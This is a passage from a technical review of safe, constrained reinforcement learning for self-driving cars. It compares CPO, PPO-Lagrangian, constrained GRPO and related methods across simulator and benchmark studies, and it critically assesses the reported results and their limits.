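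C-TRPO met the limit on all three speed-limit tasks but on only one of the four tasks with scattered hazards. Milosevic and colleagues' tests showed the same pattern.

PID's results depend heavily on tuning. When the car had to steer to a goal, PID earned less than a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's return, whereas Achiam found that a proportional term could reduce violations while preserving the return. Different gains most likely explain the discrepancy.

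CSPO met the limit on all seven tasks and had the highest return on five. But its designers ran the comparison, and they chose a different κ for the walking robots than for the steering tasks. CPO's results may also partly reflect OmniSafe's implementation, since the documented code contains errors.

These costs were measured only at the end of training, and the paper's separate measurements of recovery during training leave out both CPO and C-TRPO. The most relevant comparison for safety during training is the one by Milosevic and colleagues, described in the previous section. CPO mostly had a lower total violation there than CUP and FOCOPS, which also adjust ν gradually.

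That result conflicts with the Safety Gym cost rates, although the tasks and measures differ. Total violation is the better guide for a real car, but these totals come from tests of CUP and FOCOPS, not PPO-Lagrangian. The claim that CPO is safer than PPO-Lagrangian during training remains plausible but unproven.

### Choosing a method

Besides computation, compatibility is a reason to choose PPO for large networks. Schulman and colleagues note that TRPO is incompatible with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with networks that share weights between the policy and the value estimates. Large driving networks often share weights so that they process each camera image only once.

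With several limits, a Lagrangian method keeps one penalty weight ν for each and updates them separately. CPO has to solve for all of its penalty weights together at every update, and its simple formula covers only one limit. Both Safety Gym and the newer tests combined all hazards into a single cost, so the advice on multiple limits below is based on this difference in design rather than on test results.

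| Need | Suggested method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at every update | CPO or C-TRPO, starting well within a deliberately strict limit | Can still exceed the limit, especially among scattered hazards |
| Simple to run | PPO-Lagrangian | Cost swings around the limit, and α depends on the scale of rewards and costs |
| Large networks | PPO-Lagrangian, or CSPO for faster recovery | No bound on the violation from one update |
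| Many limits | PPO-Lagrangian with a separate ν for each limit | Each ν can lag, and a change in one affects the others |

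## Driving policies trained from scratch in simulators

Researchers have tested CPO and its alternatives mostly on simulated robots, but several groups have also trained driving policies under a cost limit. These groups train a network from scratch in a driving simulator, where a crash harms nobody. Wen and colleagues applied CPO to driving most directly, with a variant called parallel CPO. Most later studies build on PPO and learned penalty weights instead.

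### How parallel CPO works

CPO's recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward, makes sense if the policy drives badly. But a high cost can also come from a bad starting position. A car that starts at the edge of the lane, pointing outwards, will leave the lane under almost any policy. A recovery step would then slow learning by altering a policy that may drive well everywhere else.

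Parallel CPO therefore has several cars drive at once with the same policy. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Each car drives a short stretch, 16 time steps in the experiments, on its own part of the road.
2. The program sets up CPO's update problem separately for each car's batch and checks whether the limit looks reachable.
3. It updates the policy using only the batches that pass this check. If none passes, it takes a recovery step.

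If each car's batch has a 30% chance of failing, a program with one car takes a recovery step in 30% of iterations. With four independent cars, all four batches fail in 0.8% of iterations.

But the rejected batches contain the most evidence of danger. In the lane-keeping task, a departure adds up to 100 to a batch's estimated cost, against a limit of 1, so a batch with a departure will probably fail the check. The policy then learns only from cars that stayed in the lane, which makes the cost look well below the limit. A separate network that estimates future cost partly compensates for this, because it learns from every batch. The method relies heavily on this network because, with γ = 0.95, about 44% of the discounted weight, counted from the start of a 16-step batch, falls after the batch ends.

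The published check appears to be reversed. In the notation of "Computing a constrained update", it accepts a batch only if the excess c is positive and e = δ − c²/s is negative. Under those conditions, the policy is over the limit and can't get back to it within the trust region, so CPO needs a recovery step. A program that followed the printed rule would learn mainly from such batches, for which CPO's formula for λ requires the square root of a negative number. The code used in the experiments presumably rejects these batches and accepts the others.

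Even the reversed check would be too strict and reject some usable batches, because Wen and colleagues combine the trust-region bound from the main text of the original CPO paper with the test from its appendix. The published algorithm also has no line search, so it does not test the new policy on the batch before the cars drive with it.

### Lane keeping

The first experiment uses the lane-keeping task from the first section, with a cost of 100 for leaving the lane, a cost limit of 1 and δ = 0.001. Four cars were trained at once on a model of a closed-loop test track. Wen and colleagues trained parallel CPO, CPO and PPO five times each, with the same network design.

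All three methods eventually learned to keep the car in its lane, but the PPO car left the lane several times during training. CPO and parallel CPO kept the average cost below the limit, and Wen and colleagues report that the parallel CPO cars stayed in their lanes throughout. Parallel CPO learned about 35% faster than CPO and over 70% faster than PPO.

It is surprising that no car left the lane, given that training began with an untrained network. At 50 km/h, a car with a typical 2.7-metre wheelbase and its front wheels held at 3 degrees moves from the centre of the lane to the edge in about 0.9 seconds. The published curves show average distances from the centre, which could hide brief departures from the lane.

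The speed comparison depends on how much driving each method did. Wen and colleagues do not say whether CPO and PPO also used four cars. If each used only one, parallel CPO may have collected four times as much data per epoch (the paper's unit of training time), which could explain the 35% gain by itself.

Lane keeping is also an easy test of a cost limit. The reward already favours safe driving, so PPO learned to stay near the centre without a cost limit.

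### Three cars at an intersection

The second experiment is harder because speed and safety conflict. Three cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, each on a fixed path and with a random starting position and speed. A single policy sets the acceleration of all three. Their speeds stay between 6 and 14 metres per second (22 to 50 km/h), so no car can stop to let another pass.

The reward is 10 for each car that gets through, another 10 when the whole task succeeds, and −1 per time step. A collision has a cost of 50, and the cost limit is 5.

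| Method | Final return | Epochs to get there | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel CPO | 0 | about 800 | near 5 |
| CPO | −5 | about 1,400 | near 5 |
| PPO | −15 | not stated | near 30 |

Wen and colleagues give 0 as the highest possible return. Without discounting, a return of 0 means that all three cars got through in 40 steps, and −5 means that they took 45. Parallel CPO therefore gets the cars through about five time steps sooner than CPO and learns faster, but it is again unclear how much data each method had.

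PPO's high cost is weak evidence about the value of a trust region or a limit. The reward contains no term for collisions, and Wen and colleagues do not mention giving PPO any cost signal. If PPO had none, it could learn to avoid collisions only because a crash might forfeit the rewards for getting through. The experiment would then show that a program given information about collisions causes fewer collisions than one without it. PPO with a crash penalty, or PPO-Lagrangian, would have been a fairer comparison.

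The limit was also very loose. At 50 per collision, a cost of 5 corresponds to one collision in ten episodes before discounting. Discounting makes it looser still, because later collisions count for less:

| Time of collision | Discounted cost | Share of episodes that may end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 10% |
| Step 20 | 17.9 | 28% |
| Step 40 | 6.4 | 78% |

Wen and colleagues treat a cost close to the limit as a good result because greater caution would slow the cars. That is correct for the problem they set, but nobody would accept such a policy at a real junction. Keeping collisions to one in a million crossings would require a limit of 0.00005 or lower.

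The reported return and cost are also hard to reconcile. If a collision ends the episode, the cars miss some of the rewards for getting through, so a policy that crashes in a tenth of episodes should average less than the maximum return. Either the cost ended well below 5 or the return ended somewhat below 0.

On the paper's two small tasks, CPO and parallel CPO kept the average cost at or near a limit while the policy learned, but a version of PPO that probably had no information about the cost did not. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that parallel CPO can guarantee safety constraints during learning "for general autonomous driving tasks".

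### Checking the next few steps in MetaDrive

MetaDrive is a simulator that assembles random road maps from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to test PPO with two constraints. The long-term constraint is the usual limit on expected cost, where each collision or lane departure adds 1 to the cost. The short-term constraint requires the car to stay out of dangerous states for the next five steps. Fixed rules define those states by speed, time to collision and heading.

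A separate network learns to judge five-step stretches of driving. Its output B should be positive if the stretch contains a dangerous state and zero or negative otherwise. Each constraint has its own penalty weight, and PPO uses the combined advantage

A − λ_l A_C − λ_s B,

where A is the reward advantage, A_C is the cost advantage, and λ_l and λ_s are the long-term and short-term penalty weights. Training starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.5. For an action with A = 0.5, A_C = 0.2 and B = 0.4, the combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.2 = 0.28. The short-term term penalises danger before a crash happens, much as CPO's failure predictor does. Unlike the weights in the standard primal-dual rule, these rise after a violation but do not fall when the car drives safely.

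Hu and colleagues trained on 20 random maps for 10 million steps and tested on 20 new ones. The roads had three lanes, with 12 other vehicles per kilometre in each lane. The last column of the table shows the total cost divided by the number of completed trips.

| Method | Trips completed | Cost per trip | Cost per completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71% | 15.25 | 21.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 | 4.1 |
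| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 | 5.8 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 | 4.8 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 | 1.4 |

PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost per trip by 83% compared with PPO and completed only slightly fewer trips. This is good evidence that a learned penalty can make a simulated car much safer. TRPO-Lagrangian had an even lower cost per trip, but its car reached the destination on about a quarter of trips, and a car that stops or fails early has fewer chances to collide with something.

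The method with two constraints clearly completed the most trips. Its cost was only 0.26 below TRPO-Lagrangian's, and both costs varied by about 1 between groups of test drives. This variation comes from repeated tests, so it does not measure how much retraining the policies would change the results. The published settings omit the value of the long-term limit, so readers cannot tell which methods met it.

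Even the best policy averaged more than one collision or departure per trip. In separate tests of 50 drives per scenario, it completed every trip at ramps, sharp left turns and intersections, and 94% at roundabouts. At roundabouts and intersections, its cost was higher than that of another constrained method, EPO, although EPO completed fewer trips. Hu and colleagues explain that their car tended to wait its turn and was hit by other vehicles, which could not respond sensibly.

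These comparisons do not include CPO. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares its PPO-based method, IP3O, with CPO, but only on simulated robots. IP3O gives the policy a small bonus for staying under the cost limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The paper also tests a version for several cooperating cars in MetaDrive, where it earned about as much reward as two other multi-car versions of PPO. The paper reports no costs for that test, so the results do not show whether the cars drove more safely.

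### Traffic rules as costs in CARLA

Some traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a car must wait at a red light until it turns green. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program converts each rule into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and adds a cost when the car breaks the rule. The policy receives the automaton's state as part of its input, so its actions can depend on which rules currently apply. Training then proceeds as in PPO-Lagrangian.

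They tested this method, PPO-LTL, in CARLA, a widely used simulator of city driving with realistic images and vehicle physics. They trained every policy in one small town, with three runs per method and 100,000 steps per run. At ten steps a second, each run is less than three hours of driving, and 1% of the training that Hu and colleagues used.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Final penalty weight |
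|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% | 0.01 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% | 0.03 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% | 0.00 |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 26.9% | 0.00 |

The difference between PPO and PPO-Lagrangian is far smaller than the variation between runs. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight stayed close to zero, so it trained almost like plain PPO. The limit hardly ever had any effect, so the experiment was a poor test of the method and gives little evidence against it.

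PPO-LTL's collision rates are lower, but with three runs these differences too could be due to chance. Under the looser limit, its gain in route completion over PPO-Lagrangian is large compared with the variation between runs. Temporal logic may not be the reason, because a version with a cost only for collisions completed slightly more of the route on average, though its results varied widely. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule from PPO-LTL, the collision rate was 0.159, no higher than with the rule under the looser limit.

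The stricter version also missed its own limit by a wide margin, with an average cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02.

The collision rates are best read as relative scores. Zhang and colleagues define them as violations divided by time steps, but they list 8 collisions for PPO and an episode length of 4,030 steps, which would give a rate of about 0.002.

None of these policies could drive a route reliably. Another method in the comparison had a fairly low collision rate of 0.173 mainly because its car barely moved. Because training was so short, the experiment mostly compares how the policies fail, and it is weak evidence about how the methods would perform after full training.

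### When penalty weights destabilise training

In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a car to follow a planned path and speed while avoiding one parked vehicle and one moving vehicle. The scenarios were lane changes, overtaking and intersections without traffic lights, mostly at 60 to 90 km/h. Each method trained for 100,000 iterations on two graphics processors, or roughly ten years of simulated driving.

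Two Lagrangian methods, one based on PPO and one on the older DDPG algorithm, trained unstably. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty weight, which grew when the car was unsafe and enlarged the policy gradient in proportion, making the updates erratic. The networks' value estimates also fluctuated sharply, and the policies swung between better and worse driving.

The form of the penalty probably contributed to the instability. Yang and colleagues describe a Lagrangian objective that multiplies the weight by the violation when there is one and by zero otherwise, so the weight can rise but never fall. The standard rule lets the weight fall, and many implementations also rescale the objective to limit the size of the gradient. The results are a reason to be wary of unbounded penalty weights, but they do not show that every Lagrangian method is unstable.

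Their own method has no penalty weight. It gives the car a budget z for its remaining tracking error and trains the policy to minimise

max(V_h, V_l − z),

where V_h is the greatest danger on the rest of the trip and V_l is the remaining tracking error. V_h is positive if the car would collide, leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. Suppose V_l is 3 and z is 4, so that V_l − z = −1. If V_h is 0.2, it is the larger number, and training reduces the danger. If V_h is −1.5, training reduces the tracking error instead. As with CPO's recovery step, safety takes over completely when it needs to, but no growing weight inflates the gradient. On the road, the program searches at every step for the smallest budget at which it predicts a safe trip, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

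Yang and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real electric vehicle's hardware, linked to simulated traffic. Their method was safe in all six test scenarios. The DDPG-based method and a conventional, non-learning controller were each safe in four, and the PPO-based method was safe in two. In two scenarios, the PPO-based policy followed its planned path into the parked vehicle.

The comparison uses one training run per method and one trial per scenario, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With a different random seed, PPO-Lagrangian might have done much better or worse. They also tested initial penalty weights from 4 to 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. Tracking worsened as the weight increased, with no clear gain in safety.

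### A trust region at busy intersections

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned penalty with a limit on KL divergence, making it one of the few studies to test a trust region on a driving task. It uses the traffic simulator SUMO to create intersections without traffic lights. A group of networks predicts the next few steps of the scene. The program then calculates a "fear" signal from the predicted risk of collision and the uncertainty of the predictions, and uses this signal as the cost. When the signal is strong, an emergency policy replaces the planned action with the nearest one that brakes hard enough.

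The table shows the share of episodes without a collision as Rong and colleagues removed one part after another. Scene A is a left turn across oncoming traffic. In Scene B, the car drives straight while another vehicle suddenly turns in from the side.

| Version | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Without the emergency policy | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Also without the fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
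| Also without the KL limit | 94.0% | 94.9% |

Removing the cost made driving less safe in both scenes, particularly in the busier Scene B. Removing the KL limit led to about four more collisions per 150-episode training round in Scene A and about two fewer in Scene B. The average reward fell slightly in both.

Rong and colleagues had already removed the cost when they removed the KL limit, so their test does not show whether a trust region helps a policy stay within a cost limit. A more useful test would have kept the cost and removed only the KL limit. Even the policy trained with the full method collided about once every 41 crossings in Scene B, far too often for a real road.

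### What the simulators leave out

Other road users are the largest omission. In the intersection task by Wen and colleagues, one policy controls every car, so no driver does anything unexpected. In MetaDrive, the other vehicles follow simple rules and may hit a car that is giving way, so a policy trained there could learn that giving way is dangerous. In Scene B, the vehicle that suddenly turns in always appears 39 seconds into the simulation, so a policy could learn to expect it. Apart from the CARLA experiment, the tests described above include no pedestrians or cyclists.

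The policies also receive cleaner information than a real car would. The MetaDrive policies receive 49 numbers, including distances to nearby objects and the car's own speed. The CARLA policies receive images with every pixel labelled, for example as "road" or "vehicle". Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, note that CARLA can supply these labels directly from the simulated world. A real car has to infer them from camera images and sometimes gets them wrong. Yang and colleagues assume that vehicles share their positions by radio without delays or lost messages, and warn that missing messages would make their controller less safe.

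The simulators also simplify vehicle physics. Wen and colleagues use a "bicycle" model, which treats each pair of wheels as one. Yang and colleagues use a more detailed model, which assumes that sideways tyre force grows in proportion to the tyre's slip angle. That assumption is reasonable in gentle driving but fails in a skid, when safety matters most. Yang and colleagues suggest varying the car's mass and tyre stiffness during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of vehicles.

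These gaps affect what the cost limit means. A limit of one crash in 1,000 simulated trips does not reliably indicate how often a policy would crash on real roads unless the simulator produces dangerous situations about as often as real traffic does, and none of these studies tested whether theirs did.

### How common cost limits are in driving research

Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that use reinforcement learning in CARLA. Over 80% rely on *model-free* methods, which learn directly from experience without predicting how the world will respond. They give PPO, SAC and DQN as typical examples. None of these has a cost limit in its standard form. PPO and SAC both train a policy alongside value estimates, but SAC also reuses old data and rewards varied behaviour. DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the best, which suits choices such as whether to change lanes.

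The 80% figure shows which methods driving researchers usually start from, but not how many of these papers set a cost limit, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are model-free too. Li and colleagues, whose survey covers motion planning in any simulator, likewise describe PPO and SAC as the dominant methods. They attribute PPO's popularity to its stable updates and simple implementation, and SAC's to its efficient use of data.

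Studies that do set a limit tend to add it to one of these familiar methods. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both started from PPO, and none of the driving comparisons after 2020 described above includes CPO. The 2020 experiments by Wen and colleagues are therefore the main direct evidence of how well CPO performs at controlling a car. Nobody appears to have repeated them with a competing method that also receives the cost signal, although both tasks are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

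## Fine-tuning pretrained driving models under limits

Developers train many recent driving models to imitate recorded human driving, then use reinforcement learning to correct the remaining mistakes. This second stage, known as *fine-tuning*, starts from a policy that can already drive, so it avoids the long early period in which a random policy crashes constantly.

Imitation training alone leaves gaps in safety. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that it usually penalises distance from the human's path equally in every direction. If the human stopped behind a stationary car, a plan that stops a metre earlier gets the same penalty as one that stops a metre further on, although only the second may hit the car.

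In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) add constraints to fine-tuning. They first train Qwen2.5-VL, a general 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, on 83 hours of driving in Japan and 92,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings. The model writes out its planned path for the next four seconds. They then use about 11,000 further scenes for reinforcement learning, with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction.

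### What remains of the trust region

TRPO and CPO compare each new policy with the one that gathered the latest data. Fine-tuning methods usually keep a fixed copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*, and apply a penalty for the new policy's KL divergence from this copy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers first used to improve mathematical reasoning in language models, combines this penalty with PPO's clipping.

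A trust region limits each policy update but not the total change over many updates. In the earlier steering example, with σ = 0.1 radians and δ = 0.001, ten updates in the same direction shift the mean angle by 2.6 degrees. The divergence from the starting policy is then 0.1, or 100 times δ. A reference penalty discourages this drift but does not bound any single update.

A large enough gain also outweighs the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses between two manoeuvres with probability 0.5 each, and one has an advantage 0.1 higher than the other. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the value that Girgis and colleagues use, the best policy picks the better manoeuvre 99.3% of the time, and its divergence from the reference is 0.65.

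The results suggest that the penalty was weak. The average distance between the model's planned paths and the human driver's rose from 2.5 metres before reinforcement learning to 9.1 metres after one version of GRPO without limits. Staying close to the reference would not have made the model safe, because the reference left the drivable area in 21% of the recorded test scenes.

Clipping alone does not bound policy updates, so their size depends heavily on the number and size of the gradient steps. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested this with Roach, an established PPO-based driving method that takes 960 small gradient steps per batch. When they switched to a learning rate 25 times higher and its accompanying schedule, but kept the other settings, the driving score fell from 22 to 2 out of 100.

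### Comparing plans within a group

GRPO needs no value network. For each scene, the model generates a group of plans (16 in the driving experiments), and a simulator scores them. The advantage of a plan is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four plans score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for progress, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the two faster plans more likely.

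Avoiding a separate model for estimating values saves a lot of computation when models are large. To run PPO for comparison, Girgis and colleagues had to add a second 3-billion-parameter model for this purpose.

Constrained GRPO adds an indicator cost for each type of violation and limits each type to 1% of plans. It learns the cost weights as other Lagrangian methods do, and the reward and cost weights always add up to 1. The reward is an average of scores for progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping.

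### Why reward and cost must be normalised separately

The obvious way to combine the signals is to subtract the weighted costs from the weighted reward and then normalise the result within the group. Girgis and colleagues prove that this changes the weights. The effective weight of each signal becomes

learned weight × (standard deviation of that signal ÷ standard deviation of the mixed score),

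with both standard deviations measured within the group.

In an example with the four plans above, the learned weights are 0.1 on progress and 0.9 on leaving the road. All four plans stay on a straight road, but on a bend the fastest one leaves the road and has a cost of 1.

| Signal | Learned weight | Effective weight, straight road | Effective weight, bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 |
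| Leaving the road | 0.9 | 0 | 1.02 |

On the straight road, the mixed scores are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. Normalising stretches them back to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the policy learns to go faster as if there were no cost. Raising the weight on leaving the road to 0.99 would change nothing, because the normalisation cancels any reduction in the weight on progress.

Normalising each signal separately and applying the weights afterwards fixes this. The advantages on the straight road are then −0.13, −0.04, 0.04 and 0.13. On the bend they are 0.39, 0.47, 0.56 and −1.42. Progress has a weight of 0.1 in both scenes, and raising the weight on cost now reduces the incentive to drive faster everywhere.

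The straight-road case may explain what happened on NAVSIM when Girgis and colleagues mixed the signals before normalising them. The weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the reward fell almost to zero, yet progress kept increasing and compliance never reached its target. When they normalised the signals separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps.

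In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery to keep charged, mixing first had the opposite effect. Violations fell almost to zero even though the learned weights on cost were small, and the agent reached its goal less often than with separate normalisation.

A drawback of separate normalisation is that the learned weights no longer set fixed penalties for violating the limits. Before weighting, a plan that violates a limit has a cost advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one of 16 to do so, but only 1 if eight do. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the update does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

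A group also provides no information about a cost if all its plans comply with the limit or all violate it. If violations occurred independently in 1% of plans, 85% of groups of 16 would contain none. CPO has the same problem when a batch contains no crashes.

### Results on NAVSIM-v2

Girgis and colleagues tested the models on the harder scenes of the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. Stage 1 has 450 recorded scenes, and stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a shifted position or heading and has to correct itself. The simulator carries out each four-second plan without letting the model revise it, while other vehicles react according to a simple driver model.

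The benchmark score multiplies a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping by the results of four pass-or-fail checks, which cover at-fault collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. A plan that fails any check scores zero, unless the human driver made the same mistake.

In the table, the last three columns are for Stage 1.

| Fine-tuning method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress |
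|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, mixed first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

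Training the model directly on the benchmark score lowered its score. Progress rose, but so did collisions, from 4.7% to 10.3% of scenes. A score of zero does not show which check a plan failed, and a group in which every plan scores zero provides no training signal.

All three methods with learned weights beat the imitation model in Stage 1. None of the fixed-weight versions did, not even one tuned to the imitation model's weaknesses. This is good evidence for setting limits instead of guessing weights.

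Constrained GRPO had the best Stage 1 score, but it barely reduced collisions. It cut departures from the drivable area from 21.1% to 7.2%, while collisions fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%, or about two scenes out of 450. PPO-Lagrangian reduced collisions to 1.4%, and it also had fewer than Constrained GRPO in Stage 2 (10.5% against 14.7%). The benchmark treats a collision and a departure as equally bad, so a designer who considers collisions worse might well prefer PPO-Lagrangian, despite its slower driving and extra computation.

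The results give one figure per method, with no measure of how much retraining would change it, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. A rule-based planner given the exact positions of everything around it scored 0.834 and 0.687, higher than any of the learned models.

### What a 99% target does and does not promise

The limits required 99% compliance, but Constrained GRPO reached only 95.7% on collisions and 92.8% on the drivable area in Stage 1, and 85.3% and 83.0% in Stage 2. Departures from the drivable area were about seven times the 1% limit in Stage 1 and 17 times the limit in Stage 2.

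The target applies to the average over the training scenes. If training settles at the limit, about 99% of the plans sampled in those scenes comply. The method does not guarantee that rate in new scenes, let alone in scenes chosen for their difficulty.

Girgis and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics problems show a similar gap. They set targets of 75%, 90% and 95% correct answers for language models of three sizes. All three met their targets in training but scored 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% on new problems.

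Even meeting all three limits would be a weak safety standard. An hour of driving contains 900 four-second stretches, so a 1% failure rate on each would mean leaving the drivable area nine times an hour, though the rate would presumably be lower on easy roads. The limits also apply separately, so up to 3% of plans could break at least one.

A stricter limit might not help. If the model cannot meet a limit, the weight on it keeps growing at the expense of the others, and Girgis and colleagues warn that training can stall. They suggest tightening the limits gradually as the model improves.

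### Improving a model without limits

Other researchers have improved driving models without setting a limit on harm. Jaeger and colleagues had much more success with a reward resembling the all-or-nothing score. Their policy, CaRL, earns reward only for completing its route. A collision ends the trip, and lesser faults such as speeding reduce the reward.

The result depended on the size of the *mini-batch*, the amount of data used for each gradient step. In the CARLA simulator, increasing the mini-batch from 256 to 1,024 steps raised the score with the new reward from 21 to 38, but lowered the score with Roach's more complicated reward from 34 to 2. CaRL scored 64 after 300 million training steps with still larger mini-batches.

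Several differences may explain why this worked when GRPO on the benchmark score did not. A CaRL car that crashes keeps most of the reward it earned beforehand, so the reward still distinguishes a late crash from an early one. CaRL also had far more data than Girgis and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used only about 350,000 sampled plans. But CaRL started from a random policy and received exact information about its surroundings, and Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work.

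Simple rewards can also avoid unintended incentives. Roach's reward function steadily rewarded a car for standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light until the next red one.

DriveDPO uses pairs of plans instead of a reward. Its policy chooses among 8,192 standard trajectories. For each scene, the program samples 1,024 of them and picks a preferred one that is both safe and close to the human's path. It pairs this with a rejected one, the most human-like of the sampled trajectories with a low safety score. Training then minimises

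−ln S(β[ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]),

where S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and π_ref is the reference model. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred trajectory and halving that of the rejected one lowers this loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

The loss depends on only two trajectories at a time, so the probabilities of the others can drift. Shang and colleagues added a KL penalty to reduce this drift. On the original NAVSIM, the preference stage raised the score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 1.5%, and departures from the drivable area fell from 2.7% to 1.9%. These figures are not comparable with the NAVSIM-v2 results, which use a different score and harder scenes.

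*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. Fine-tuning uses GRPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. The reward covers the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the planned path, and the path itself, with a fixed penalty for collisions. In tests of a 0.5-billion-parameter version, 6.9% of plans had a close encounter before reinforcement learning, compared with 6.2% after training on reasoning and consistency, and 3.7% when the reward also included safety.

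These are real improvements, but without a limit the designers could not have specified them in advance.

### Editing a policy only where it fails

Fine-tuning can also damage skills the model already had. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, avoid changing the original network at all. They add a second network that proposes corrections, and a gate that decides when to use them:

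new plan = original plan + gate × correction.

The gate is 0 while the original policy can be expected to stay safe. It switches to 1 when that policy is heading towards an unsafe state but a correction could still bring the car back to a state the policy can handle. It returns to 0 once the car is back in such a state.

Two further networks control the gate. One estimates whether the original policy will stay safe from the current state, and the other estimates whether the car can recover, giving higher values to faster recoveries. The gate opens when the safety estimate falls below 0.3 and the recovery estimate is at least 0.1, and it closes when the safety estimate exceeds 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents the gate from switching back and forth.

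Guan and Li tested this method on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that changed the whole network and was trained on the same unsafe scenarios.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Edited | 117 | 13 | 140 |
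| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |

Editing reduced the number of unsafe scenarios by 43%, while ordinary reinforcement learning almost tripled it. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary fine-tuning, because that method trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed, and Guan and Li do not mention a KL penalty. Adding safe scenarios or such a penalty might have preserved more of the original policy's skill.

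Policy editing deliberately makes large changes in a few rare states, which a trust region can allow by accident. In scenarios that were already safe, the gate was open only 1.2% of the time.

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a state from which it can recover. The proof assumes that the present state and action fully determine the next state, and that the gate identifies safe and recoverable states without error. In practice, the gate relies on network estimates, and the 13 newly unsafe scenarios show that the guarantee does not hold exactly.

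The definition of safety matters too. In one example, a car slows for a red light and another vehicle hits it from the side. The edited policy avoids the collision with three brief corrections that make the car speed up. Only collisions and departures from the drivable area count as unsafe, so nothing in this definition discourages accelerating towards a red light.

### Updating only when confidence is high

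A car in service already has a policy that works reasonably well, so a cautious developer may want to use a learned policy only where it is probably better. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* for a car with a rule-based policy. The learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

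*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) measures confidence in a learned policy by training several value networks and counting how many assign it the higher value. If nine out of ten do, the estimated probability that the policy is better is 0.9. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) applies a similar test to a policy learned from human demonstrations and a second policy trained further to increase reward. The car uses the second policy only when the probability that it will earn more reward exceeds a threshold.

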